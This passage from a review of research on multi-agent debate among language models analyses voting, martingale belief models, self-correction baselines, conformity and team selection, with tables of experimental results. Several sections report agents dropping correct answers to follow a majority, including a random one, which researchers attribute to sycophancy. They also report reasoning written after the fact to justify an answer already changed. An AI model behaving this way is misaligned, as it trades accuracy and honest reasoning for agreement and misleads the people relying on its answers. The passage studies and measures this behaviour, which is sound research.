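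The agent next reads all five answers, its own included, and adds one count for each. Since every agent is right with probability 0.6, the five answers contain on average 3 right and 2 wrong ones. The expected new belief is

(3 + 3) / (5 + 5) = 0.6.

The same holds for any starting counts. If an agent has *S* counts in total and a belief of *p*, it begins with *pS* counts for the right answer. Reading *n* answers from agents with the same belief adds *np* more on average, so

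expected new belief = (*pS* + *np*) / (*S* + *n*) = *p*.

A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value always equals its current value. Choi and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, from which someone repeatedly draws a ball and returns it with another of the same colour. The mix in the urn changes with every draw, but on average it doesn't drift toward either colour.

Beliefs can still change a lot within a single debate. The table shows what can happen when five agents each start with a belief of 0.6 and there are only two possible answers.

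| Right answers among the first five | Probability (%) | Vote | Belief after reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | wrong | 0.3 |
| 1 | 7.7 | wrong | 0.4 |
| 2 | 23.0 | wrong | 0.5 |
| 3 | 34.6 | right | 0.6 |
| 4 | 25.9 | right | 0.7 |
| 5 | 7.8 | right | 0.8 |

The last three rows add up to 68.3%, the chance that the vote is right. The beliefs in the last column, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.6. Voting therefore makes the group more accurate than its members, while reading the answers leaves each member, on average, as accurate as before.

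### Voting again after the exchange

The theorem concerns a single agent's belief, but a debate usually ends with a vote too. In the example, the majority of the five agents is right 68.3% of the time before the exchange, 66.7% when they answer again from their new beliefs, and 66.2% after another exchange.

The vote gets slightly worse because debate makes the agents more likely to be wrong together. If the first answers happen to be mostly wrong, every agent's belief falls at once, and a vote can't average out an error that all the agents share. If the agents had started at 0.4 instead, debate would have raised the vote from 31.7% to 33.3%. In this model, debate has almost no effect on the final vote, and whether it helps or hurts depends on whether the agents start out more likely to be right than wrong.

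Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Self-Debate*, express the loss of independence as a smaller number of voters. If the correlation between any two agents' answers is ρ, then *N* agents are worth about

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.7. Batra and colleagues used the same formula, with ρ as the correlation in whether agents are right, for three copies of a model on questions where the first answers had differed. After twelve exchanges, the three agents were worth only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters. When the agents revised their answers as often without seeing one another's, they were worth 1.70 to 2.10. A vote at the end of a long debate is therefore close to asking one agent.

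### When more votes help

Choi and colleagues prove a second theorem about voting without debate. If each agent is more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer, a large enough group of independent agents will almost certainly choose the right one. This holds even if each agent is wrong more often than right. For example, 40% accuracy is enough if each wrong answer is less likely than that.

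Let Δ be the gap between the probabilities of the right answer and the most likely wrong one, and let *K* be the number of possible answers. If the number of agents *N* is greater than *K*/Δ², then

chance that the vote is right ≥ 1 − exp(−*N*(Δ/√*K* − 1/√*N*)²).

This guarantee is very conservative. With two answers at 0.6 and 0.4, Δ is 0.2 and the theorem applies only to groups of more than 50 agents. A separate bound for agents that are right more than half the time covers smaller groups, but for five agents at 0.6 it guarantees only 9.5% accuracy, far below the exact 68.3%. The theorem is useful for showing how voting accuracy changes as groups grow. By direct calculation, 25 such agents are right 84.6% of the time and 101 are right about 98% of the time.

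When a wrong answer is the most likely one, adding voters makes the result worse. If each agent has a 40% chance of being right and there are two possible answers, a majority vote is correct 31.7% of the time with five agents and only 15.4% of the time with 25. A real benchmark also contains questions on which the right answer is the most likely one, so as voters are added, the score levels off near the share of those questions.

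### Agents that read the reasons

The counting model ignores everything in a message except its final answer, but real agents also respond to the rest. Batra and colleagues used the debate procedure of Choi and colleagues and showed Qwen3.5-9B different parts of its peers' messages. They measured how likely the agent was to choose a disagreeing peer's answer relative to its own earlier one. Showing only the final answers multiplied this ratio by about 1.8, and showing the reasoning without the final line multiplied it by about 3.7. The reasoning may still have revealed the answer, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two effects.

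Responding to arguments isn't enough to make a team more accurate, however. If wrong arguments persuade as well as right ones, belief still has no tendency to move toward the truth. Liu and colleagues add the missing step to the model by letting each agent check the arguments privately and add counts of its own. In the earlier example, suppose the agent adds one count after its check and picks the right answer 80% of the time. Its expected belief becomes

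(3 + 3 + 0.8) / (5 + 5 + 1) = 0.618.

A check that was right only 60% of the time would leave the belief at 0.6. Even a good check has less effect in later rounds, because each new count is a smaller share of the total. This, together with the growing correlation between agents, could explain why the first exchange tends to be the most useful.

Giving some answers more weight can also create an upward drift. Zhu and colleagues prove that expected belief rises if agents weight answers by stated confidence and the more confident answers are more often right. If three right answers each count double and two wrong ones count once, the agent's belief goes from 0.6 to 9/13, or 0.69. Models are often confident when they are wrong, so Zhu and colleagues trained theirs to report and use confidence properly. A debate without that training may not meet the condition.

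Agents also give extra weight to their own words. Batra and colleagues found that labelling a peer's message as the agent's own made the agent two to four times as likely to choose the answer in that message over the alternative. This preference alone doesn't invalidate the martingale argument, because when all the agents are equally accurate, an agent's own answer is as likely to be right as any other agent's.

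### Agents that are not alike

An agent's belief is a martingale only if it equals the average belief of the agents it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition. An agent that reads only its own earlier answers does too, so in this model self-correction also leaves the expected belief unchanged.

A ring of identical agents can break the condition. Suppose four agents each start with one count for the right answer and one for a wrong answer, and only agent 1 answers correctly. Belief in the right answer falls to 2/5 for agents 1, 2 and 4, which read agent 1's answer, and to 1/5 for agent 3, which doesn't. In the next round, agent 3's belief is expected to rise and those of its two neighbours to fall. These expected changes cancel out, so the ring's average belief is expected to stay the same. This fits the small difference between the sparse and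 fully connected designs.

In a team of different models, the result also depends on how far each agent's belief moves during debate. Suppose a strong agent has 16 right counts out of 20 and a weak one has 2 out of 5. Their beliefs are 0.8 and 0.4, an average of 0.6. Each agent then adds both answers to its counts, and on average 1.2 of the two are right. The strong agent's expected belief falls to 17.2/22, or 0.78, and the weak agent's rises to 3.2/7, or 0.46. The average rises to 0.62 because the strong agent's belief moves less than the weak agent's, and it would fall if the weak agent's belief moved less.

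At the same conference, Hu, Tan and colleagues presented a mathematical analysis of debate among judges that starts from different assumptions and reaches a more favourable conclusion. Yoa and colleagues summarize it as a proof that debate converges to the truth if a correct answer is present at the start. They contrast it with the symmetric exchange among identical agents that Choi and colleagues assume. Neither theorem shows which assumptions real models satisfy. *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) adds that the counting argument doesn't apply to creative writing, where there is no fixed list of answers to count and quality is a matter of degree.

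### How well the measurements fit

Choi and colleagues plotted the average accuracy of the five agents over five rounds of fully connected debate and described the lines as essentially flat. That description fits Qwen on HellaSwag, where accuracy moved by less than half a percentage point, but on formal logic Qwen's accuracy fell from 49.4% to 40.5%.

The plot also seems to begin after the first exchange. On arithmetic, Qwen's first plotted value is 54.0%, although independent answers from the same model were right 81.4% of the time. On GSM8K the figures are 77.4% and 87.1%. If the plot starts there, it leaves out the largest change. The martingale argument explains why debate might fail to help, but it doesn't predict losses of 10 or 27 points from a single exchange. Ferreira and colleagues saw no such loss on arithmetic, so something about this model, prompt or answer format may be responsible.

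Choi and colleagues ran a more direct test on formal logic, using the sparse design. They ran the next round five times from the same state and compared the average accuracy afterward with the accuracy before the round. The two differed by at most 2.3 points in all six comparisons, three for each model.

Other teams' experiments show that the fit varies by model. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) recorded far more corrected majorities than lost ones in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. In *When Debate Helps*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that one Qwen model stayed close to neutral while a newer one improved.

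Batra and colleagues' comparison is the closest to a repeat of the original, but it used three agents instead of five. They counted only non-numeric questions on which the program could read every first and last answer. With both Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B, accuracy after three exchanges was 1.2 points higher than with a vote on the first answers. The 0.5-point gain with Llama 3.1 8B wasn't statistically significant. The paper calls this vote compute-matched, but the vote uses three answers per question and the debate uses twelve. The result is evidence that debate can improve slightly on a vote on multiple-choice questions, but it doesn't show that debate is the best use of nine more calls.

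### Protecting correct answers

If ordinary debate is neutral, a designer could try to make agents less likely to abandon correct answers. Choi and colleagues tested three ways to do this with Qwen2.5-7B. The first, called the oracle, freezes an agent's answer once it is correct. After five exchanges in the fully connected design, the oracle averaged 82.9% over the seven tasks, compared with 70.8% for unmodified debate.

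The oracle can't be used on new questions because it requires the correct answers. It also gives a generous estimate of what better communication could achieve. Agents that are still wrong get another attempt with every exchange, and the oracle keeps any correct answer they reach. Some of the gain would therefore appear even if the agents never read one another's messages.

The other two methods use the majority answer in place of the answer key. In the "conformist" version, an agent keeps its answer if it matched the previous round's majority. In the "follower" version, each agent adopts that majority answer with 30% probability and otherwise writes a new response. After five exchanges, the two versions averaged 75.2% and 75.8%, respectively. Both clearly improved on ordinary debate, mostly by preventing its losses on arithmetic and GSM8K. The best average with fewer exchanges was 76.3%,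 slightly below the 76.9% the five agents reached by voting before the debate.

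## Debate against self-correction and irrelevant messages

Comparing a debate with a vote on the first answers shows whether the later rounds help, but not how much of the effect comes from agents reconsidering their answers and how much from reading peers' messages. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) separated the two by running the later rounds in three versions: with peers' answers, with unrelated text instead, and with neither.

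### Three versions of the same revision

Each team had ten copies of one model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral 3 8B. The agents answered independently, revised twice and then voted. In every version, each agent received its own previous answer and the same instruction to revise. In the debate version, agents also read the answers, stated confidence and shortened reasoning of all nine peers. In the noise version, they read reasoning about other problems from the same dataset. In the self-correction version, they read nothing more, but there were still ten agents and a vote.

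Debate and self-correction may give different results partly because debate makes the prompt longer, which can distract a small model. The noise version measures the effect of the longer prompt, and the remaining difference between noise and debate shows whether the messages' relevance to the question matters. This control is imperfect because a worked solution to another problem can still suggest a useful method.

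GSM-Hard consists of grade-school word problems with the numbers replaced by larger, unusual ones. MMLU-Hard takes its questions from five MMLU subjects: college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and professional accounting. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested Qwen on 1,017 GSM-Hard questions, used 100 questions for each of the other tests, and ran every test three times.

| Task | Model | Single answer (%) | Debate (%) | Noise (%) | Self-correction (%) | Tokens, debate / self-correction |
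|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 25.6 | 58.8 | 63.2 | 61.0 | 18,240 / 5,396 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral | 24.7 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.3 | 23,816 / 10,707 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama | 19.7 | 39.3 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 17,809 / 5,335 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 57.3 | 60.7 | 65.0 | 66.7 | 17,401 / 6,170 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral | 53.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 28,631 / 12,831 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama | 46.0 | 45.0 | 43.7 | 47.7 | 18,723 / 7,009 |

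Self-correction beat debate in all six rows while using 30% to 45% as many tokens, although the two Llama differences could be due to chance. Agents that read unrelated reasoning also beat the debaters in five of the six rows. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, scored 58.6% on GSM-Hard with debate and 63.0% with self-correction.

The token counts seem to cover only the last round, since thirty calls at Qwen's 207 tokens per single answer would exceed 5,396. If the second round used as many tokens as the third, a full GSM-Hard debate with Qwen would use about 38,600 tokens and self-correction about 12,900, still a ratio of three to one.

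Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard may be partly an artifact of the token limit. Its responses in the last debate round averaged about 338 tokens, and the limit was 350, so many were probably cut short. The scoring program still found a number in more than 99% of them, but a number from an unfinished calculation may not be the agent's answer. On MMLU-Hard, the same limit made 82.2% of Ministral's last-round debate answers unreadable. When Bertalanič and Fortuna raised the limit to 1,024 tokens, debate's deficit on MMLU-Hard shrank from 26.3 points to 3.3.

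Debate's six-point deficit with Qwen on MMLU-Hard isn't very stable either. Debate scored 63%, 65% and 54% in the three runs, and self-correction scored 68%, 64% and 68%, so most of the gap comes from the third run. When the temperature was 0.7 instead of 0.4, debate led 61.7% to 60.0%, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment gives stronger evidence that peers' messages didn't help these models than that the messages did much harm.

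The experiment also doesn't show that self-correction is the best use of thirty calls, because it didn't include a vote over thirty independent answers. The first prompt limited answers to four lines and the revision prompt didn't, which may explain why revising alone helped so much here when it hadn't helped GPT-3.5 in the tests by Huang and colleagues. A single Qwen agent allowed to write a longer answer scored 66.7% on MMLU-Hard with 619 tokens, matching the score of the whole self-correcting team. Designers who want to keep the debate could have each agent read two peers instead of nine, which gave the same 60.7% with fewer than half the tokens.

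### How a round can lower accuracy

Let *p* be the share of agents that are right before a round, *a* the chance that a wrong agent becomes right, and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. The round repairs (1 − *p*)*a* of the answers and spoils *pb*, so

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*a* − *pb*.

A round leaves accuracy unchanged when *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*), raises it when *p* is below that level, and lowers it when *p* is above. If *a* and *b* stay the same, each round multiplies the distance between *p* and that level by 1 − *a* − *b*.

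Suppose *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, so that agents are twice as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Over repeated rounds, accuracy settles at 0.2/0.3, or about 67%. In the first round, a team that starts at 50% gains 10 points from repaired answers and loses 5 from spoiled ones, which brings it to 55%. A team that starts at 80% gains only 4 points and loses 8, which brings it to 76%. After another round, the two teams would be at 58.5% and 73.2%. The same exchange can therefore help or hurt a team, depending on whether it starts below or above 67%.

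The rates that Bertalanič and Fortuna measured in the last debate round give the following levels.

| Task | Model | *a* (%) | *b* (%) | Settling level (%) | Agents right after debate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen | 18.8 | 6.9 | 73 | 56.1 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral | 10.7 | 70.0 | 13 | 14.4 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama | 8.0 | 10.9 | 42 | 36.9 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen | 18.9 | 12.9 | 59 | 59.9 |
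| MMLU-Hard | Ministral | 17.7 | 14.8 | 54 | 59.0 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama | 15.8 | 21.4 | 42 | 43.8 |

Most teams ended within about five points of their level. Qwen on GSM-Hard was still well below its level and might have gained from another round.

On MMLU-Hard, a round of exchanges between Qwen agents leaves accuracy almost unchanged when 60% of them are right. It corrects 18.9% of the wrong answers (*a*), a gain of 0.4 × 18.9 = 7.6 points, and spoils 12.9% of the right ones (*b*), a loss of 0.6 × 12.9 = 7.7 points. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the exchanges constructive because *a* is higher than *b*, and they blame the vote for the team's poor result, but the exchanges hadn't improved accuracy before the vote.

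The formula also works for majorities. In 200 debates among copies of the model GLM-4.6, Li and colleagues found that debate corrected 5 of 48 wrong majorities and lost 6 of 152 right ones. A wrong majority was more than twice as likely to change as a right one, but accuracy still fell from 76.0% to 75.5% because the panel had started above 73%, the accuracy at which corrections and losses would balance.

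In practice the rates don't stay constant, because they depend on how many peers are right and how firmly agents hold their answers. Ministral's *b* on GSM-Hard, for example, rose from 55.5% in the second round to 70.0% in the third. The formula can help interpret measured rates, but it can't predict a long debate from its first exchange.

### Some answers change without any peers

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten three-agent teams from GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared each team's vote on its first answers with its vote after two exchanges. They used 100 questions from each of CommonsenseQA, MMLU and GSM8K, with five repetitions. The vote was less accurate after the exchanges in 21 of the 30 team-task combinations, including all ten on CommonsenseQA. On MMLU, one team made up of the two weaker models fell from 40% to 28%, while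 the team with one copy of each model rose from 57.8% to 63.4%.

Wynn and colleagues found that more agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. An agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no peer shared it. They then told the agents that they would receive a payoff for each correct answer and should maximize it, but this didn't make the agents keep right answers more often.

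None of these agents revised alone, so the experiment can't show how many answers would have changed anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues measured this in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), using five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions. On the 1,040 questions where the first answers differed, every agent gave a second answer under each of three conditions.

| Second answer | Answers changed (%) | Agents right on disputed questions (%) | Vote on all questions (%) | Tokens per question |
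|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 36.9 | 76.22 | 3,500 |
| Revising alone | 37.0 | 42.2 | 77.35 | 4,469 |
| After peers' answers | 46.9 | 44.5 | 77.18 | 4,522 |
| After peers' answers and reasoning | 50.6 | 45.9 | 77.35 | 7,019 |

The agents changed more than a third of their answers although they had read nothing new. A study that counts every change during a debate as peer influence would overstate that influence considerably. The size of the overstatement depends on the model. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers when revising alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%.

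Of the agents that kept their answer when revising alone, 29.3% switched to a peer's answer after seeing which answers their peers had chosen. Of these switches, 349 corrected a wrong answer, 295 replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Reading the peers' reasoning as well made individual agents more accurate but didn't improve the majority vote. Compared with revising alone, it changed the majority answer from wrong to right on 107 questions and from right to wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

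### Following the majority

Agents can also converge without becoming more accurate. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven models from seven providers judge whether short programs were correct. The models first voted blind, then went through three rounds in which they saw one another's verdicts and excerpts of the reasoning. On the 291 programs for which every response was readable, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2% after one round and to 99.3% after three. Accuracy rose from 91.8% to 92.4%, a difference of two programs. In a slightly larger sample, 96.3% of the verdict changes were toward the majority the model had just seen.

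Shu repeated the first exchange with less information, using 280 programs for the comparison.

| What each model saw | Unanimous verdicts (%) |
|---|---|
| Blind vote | 43.2 |
| Request for a second careful look, no peers | 83.6 |
| Random verdicts with stock explanations | 78.2 |
| Peers' real verdicts | 89.6 |
| Peers' real verdicts and reasoning | 93.9 |

Most of the agreement appeared without any peers. Nearly all the programs in this sample were correct, so models that withdrew mistaken objections would have ended up agreeing. When the models were shown random verdicts, 89.5% of their changes were toward the random majority, which shows that they also follow a majority that contains no information. Showing the peers' reasoning along with their verdicts raised unanimity by only 4.3 points. Shu cut each excerpt at 400 characters, which may have left out some good arguments.

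Batra and colleagues tested when agents change their answers by stopping them right after reading and making them answer before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answers that changed during debate had already changed at that point, compared with 22.3% of those that changed when agents revised alone. The reasoning these agents then wrote often justified a decision they had already made. They may still have been responding to their peers' arguments, which they had just read.

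Several researchers attribute this behaviour to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied it in five-round debates with Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They measured how often a debate failed to end with every agent right, using only questions on which the agents first disagreed and at least one was right. Without a judge, the failure rate was 55% to 86% for pairs and 27% to 52% for teams of three. This measure is strict because it counts a team of three as failing even when two members are right.

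Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how far each agent echoed its peers without independent reasoning. Across the CommonsenseQA set-ups, this score correlated at 0.90 with how often agents gave up right answers. The correlation is weaker evidence that echoing causes these losses than its size suggests, because the two measures partly overlap. A rater that sees an agent drop a right answer without a good reason will tend to call it an echo.

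Yao and colleagues also changed the agents' behaviour directly, with eight instructions that ranged from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". Two Qwen agents did worst on CommonsenseQA when both were peacemakers, but their accuracy only ranged from 82.0% to 83.9% across all combinations. The largest spread on any task was 5.9 points, for a Qwen agent paired with a Llama agent on MMLU-Pro. Yao and colleagues recommend mixing troublemakers and peacemakers, although the Qwen–Llama pair did best on CommonsenseQA when both agents were troublemakers. Changing the judge's instructions in the same way made little difference.

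### Which agents give way

Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, measured how much seven open-weight models influence one another. The models sorted texts into two classes (positive or negative, yes or no, sarcastic or literal). Each model labelled a text ten times alone and ten times after reading a peer's opposite label and explanation. The influence score is the average increase in the chance of choosing the peer's label, scaled so that 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete reversal.

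Most scores were above 0.5, and they varied about twice as much with the listening model (standard deviation 0.19) as with the speaking model (0.10). Designers can't assume that a model that answers consistently on its own will keep its answer after hearing from another model. Gemma 3 27B gave the same label all ten times to 99.95% of the texts in the sarcasm task, yet its average score as a listener was 0.89. The least consistent model when working alone, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.28.

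What an agent remembers can matter more. In the sarcasm task, the score for how much Llama 3.3 70B moved Qwen2.5-72B was only 0.13 when Qwen could see its own earlier label and explanation. Laustsen and colleagues raised it to 0.53 by removing both models' explanations, and to 0.76 by removing Qwen's entire earlier answer. The same changes had little effect on how much Qwen moved Llama.

Newer models can be much less likely to change their answers, at least on questions of opinion. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models debate 50 survey questions with no correct answer. The groups were different combinations of Qwen3.8-27B, Inkling and three versions of GPT-5.6, with friendly, neutral or hostile instructions that varied from turn to turn. Under friendly instructions, 71% to 96% of replies reported strong agreement with the previous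 message, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. But in 92.2% to 96.6% of comparisons, a model's last choice was the same as its first. When Qian secretly instructed one model to oppose the other's conclusion, the other changed its choice in 7.7% of cases, compared with 6.4% without the instruction.

Part of the difference arises because Laustsen and colleagues showed every listener an opposing answer, whereas Qian's models often agreed from the start. The models and tasks also differ. Qian's results still show that the tone of a transcript, whether polite or heated, doesn't reliably show whether a model has changed its answer.

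### When exchanges repair more than they spoil

Ferreira and colleagues' 23-model study found that debate corrected nearly twice as many answers as it spoiled, and other experiments also found more corrections than spoiled answers under certain conditions. One obvious condition is that at least one agent has the right answer. In the GPT-4o experiment, about half of the wrong agents that didn't change their answers when alone had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues compared the remaining wrong agents with right ones that had equal support from their peers. After seeing the peers' answers, 33% of the wrong agents switched to the right answer and 24% of the right agents switched to a wrong one.

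The number of correct peers also matters a great deal. When Hao and colleagues controlled what four peers answered, an agent was right 5.6% of the time with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. One correct peer helps a little, but agents mostly adopt the answer that more of their peers give.

Reasoning models may also gain more from peers. In a test of such models, Li and colleagues found that private revision left fewer correct answers than debate, but Bertalanič and Fortuna found the opposite with their three main models. They also tested a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, with mixed results. On MMLU-Hard, debate scored 90%, self-correction 87% and a vote on the first answers 86%. On GSM-Hard, debate scored 72%, slightly below the other two. With 100 questions per task, none of these differences is reliable.

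Combining different models sometimes helps too. A team of five Llama and five Ministral agents reached 62% on GSM-Hard by debating and 50% by self-correction, but the same team did better with self-correction on MMLU-Hard. *HCP-MAD* (2026) describes a mixed-model design that changed 6.38% of all answers on MMLU from wrong to right and 1.13% from right to wrong. Ordinary debate corrected nearly as many (6.11%) but changed 14.85% from right to wrong, so the mixed-model design's advantage came almost entirely from preserving right answers.

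Whether debate corrects more answers than it spoils can depend on the task. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) compares panels with a single reference model on three datasets for checking whether a text is supported by its sources. When the two gave different labels, the panel was right 54.3%, 50.2% and 29.6% of the time. These figures are a reason not to assume that a changed answer is a corrected one, though they don't measure the effect of debate alone, because the reference wasn't always the same model as the panel.

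### What agreement after debate is worth

Agents are no longer independent once they debate, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a right answer. In Shu's counts, 115 of the 291 programs had a unanimous verdict before the debate, and 93.0% of those verdicts were right. After three rounds, 289 had a unanimous verdict and 92.4% of those were right, the same as the panel's overall accuracy, so unanimity no longer helped to tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

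Shu stresses that the votes were split on 16 of the 24 errors before the debate, but unanimous on all 22 errors that remained afterward. However, the initial votes were split on 176 of the 291 programs, and 90.9% of those verdicts were right, so disagreement was only a weak sign of error in this sample. It was a stronger sign in the full set of 600 programs, which included many contested cases that later dropped out because of unreadable responses. In the full set, the blind majority was right on 65.3% of the four-to-three votes and 85.5% of the rest.

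Batra and colleagues found that unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common after debate than after private revision, across three models. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's study, an average of 90.1% of agents in the Qwen team gave the most common answer on MMLU-Hard after debating, but the team was right only 60.7% of the time. The agents' reported confidence was no better a guide to correctness. It averaged 95% and was only 1.4 points higher for agents that were right than for those that were wrong.

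A system that sends doubtful answers to a person or an automatic test should therefore use the blind vote. Shu tried replacing one model's vote with the result of running a fifth of each program's tests, which can change the outcome only when the vote is four to three. This corrected the verdicts on two programs when applied to the blind votes, but changed none when applied to the votes taken after a single exchange.

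## Recovering a correct answer that the majority missed

When a majority vote is wrong, one of the agents may still have the right answer. The debate then only has to get the agents to choose that answer, which should be easier than finding a new one. Zhao and colleagues built their account of debate on this idea, arguing that debate can beat a vote only if some agent proposes the right answer and the final step picks it even when most agents disagree.

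### Counting what a debate recovers and spoils

Suppose four agents answer 100 questions, then debate them.

| Before the debate | Questions | What the debate does | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 70 | Spoils 4 | −4 |
| An agent is right but outvoted | 12 | Recovers 6 | +6 |
| No agent is right | 18 | Finds 1 | +1 |

The score rises from 70 to 73. In general,

gain over the vote = *HR* + *NI* − *VL*.

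*H* is the share of questions on which the right answer was proposed but outvoted, which Zhao and colleagues call recoverable headroom, and *R* is the fraction of those that the debate gets right. *N* is the share on which nobody proposed the right answer, and *I* is the fraction of those that the debate gets right. *V* is the share on which the majority was right, and *L* is the fraction of those that the debate gets wrong. In the example, 0.12 × 6/12 + 0.18 × 1/18 − 0.70 × 4/70 = 0.03.

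The equation shows where a gain or loss comes from. More varied agents can increase *H*, while a better final step raises *R* or lowers *L*. The equation is not evidence that debate works, because it holds by definition for any method that starts from a vote.

On multiple-choice questions, *H* includes lucky guesses. If four agents each chose at random among four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, and no final step could identify which guess was correct.

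### Choosing agents that solve different questions

To get more right answers into the debate, Zhao and colleagues made slightly altered copies of two small open models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. They added random noise to every weight:

altered weights = original weights + σ × noise.

The noise follows a standard normal distribution, and σ was 0.0005, 0.001 or 0.002. There were 500 copies of Qwen and 300 of OLMo. On most benchmarks, the average copy was slightly less accurate than the original, but the copies didn't all fail on the same questions.

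All the copies answered a set of practice questions, and a program used the results to choose four. It began with the copy that solved the most questions, then repeatedly added the one that solved the most questions the team had missed so far. Suppose the first copy solves 90 of 100 questions. A copy that solves 80, including four of the ten the first copy missed, is a better addition than one that solves 89 but only one of those ten.

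This method needs an answer key. Another version instead scores each copy's answer by the share of all copies that gave the same answer, so it can overlook correct answers that few copies give.

The effect on coverage was small. On 300 new questions from MATH500, a set of competition problems, at least one of the four individually best copies was right on 278. Teams chosen for coverage using the answer key reached 283, and those chosen without it reached 281. The method requires access to the model's weights, and testing the Qwen copies took roughly 27 to 110 GPU-hours per dataset. A pool of 50 copies would have given almost the same coverage as 500.

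Zhao and colleagues also chose teams on AMC12, another set of competition problems, and tested those teams on 300 questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU. Their percentages correspond to the following numbers of questions.

| Model | Answer key used to choose team | Right votes before debate | Outvoted right answers | Recovered | Found | Spoiled | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
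| Qwen3-4B | No | 217 | 35 | 16 | 2 | 6 | +12 |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 226 | 25 | 12 | 1 | 9 | +4 |
| OLMo-3-7B | No | 166 | 44 | 16 | 2 | 9 | +9 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Yes | 162 | 46 | 12 | 1 | 6 | +7 |

When the debates corrected a wrong majority answer, an agent had nearly always proposed the correct one at the start. The debates failed to recover more than half of the correct answers that were initially outvoted.

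### Debate against a vote of twenty

In the main comparison, four agents answered and then exchanged answers three times, using 16 calls in total. Under the debate prompt, each agent had to check its previous answer against its peers' and write a short note before answering again. A majority vote on the final answers decided the result. The baseline was self-consistency with 20 samples.

The tests covered AMC12 (739 questions), MATH500 (300), GPQA (346) and five MMLU-Redux subjects (60 each). Zhao and colleagues averaged the eight scores with equal weight, so the five subjects make up 62.5% of the average but only 18% of the questions. The table also gives accuracy over all 1,685 questions, calculated from the separate scores.

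| Method | Qwen, average of eight (%) | Qwen, all questions (%) | OLMo, average of eight (%) | OLMo, all questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of 20, original model | 71.6 | 78.6 | 58.2 | 70.3 |
| Debate, original model | 74.8 | 80.6 | 60.1 | 70.7 |
| Vote of 20, altered copies | 75.5 | 79.6 | 60.7 | 70.7 |
| Debate, four best copies | 76.5 | 80.7 | 62.1 | 70.5 |
| Debate, coverage without answer key | 76.2 | 80.8 | 61.5 | 69.7 |
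| Debate, coverage with answer key | 77.0 | 81.1 | 62.6 | 70.4 |

With Qwen, ordinary debate led the vote by 3.2 points on the equal-weight average. Most of that lead comes from the MMLU-Redux subject labelled "Moral", where the vote got 18 of 60 questions right and debate got 30. Across the other seven scores, the lead averages 0.8 points. A vote over 20 altered copies got 42 of the same 60 right, so fixing whatever went wrong in the original vote didn't require debate.

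With OLMo, debate did worse than the vote on both mathematics benchmarks and better on GPQA, computer science and accounting. Over all the questions, it got eight more right than the vote did, a lead of half a percentage point. The more elaborate teams gained nothing by this measure. The measure is biased, since AMC12 supplies 44% of the questions, but whether a method works shouldn't depend on which average is used.

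Zhao and colleagues later ran ordinary debate and both versions of the coverage-based debate five more times. Teams chosen for coverage beat ordinary debate by 1.0 to 2.0 points on the equal-weight average, which is good evidence that varied agents help a debate. But the rerun didn't include the vote, and some debate scores changed a lot. Ordinary debate with Qwen averaged 67.7% on the Moral subject, up from 50%, with a standard deviation of only 1.5 points between runs. On GPQA, ordinary debate's lead over the vote's original score fell from 3.2 points to 1.3 with Qwen and from 3.8 to 0.4 with OLMo. On other subjects, debate scored higher than before. Measuring how much of debate's original lead remains would require rerunning the vote under the same conditions.

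The comparison roughly matches the number of answers, 16 for debate and 20 for the vote, but not the number of tokens. It's unclear which method used more tokens. Debating agents read shortened versions of their peers' answers as well as the question, but their short notes probably took fewer tokens to write than full solutions. Neither answer count includes the computation used to prepare and choose the copies.

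Voting over altered copies is the closest comparison here to a vote by the same varied team. Debate among four copies chosen using the answer key got 24 more questions right than that vote with Qwen and six fewer with OLMo. The vote used 20 copies, so these differences don't isolate the effect of discussion.

### How one agent can outweigh several

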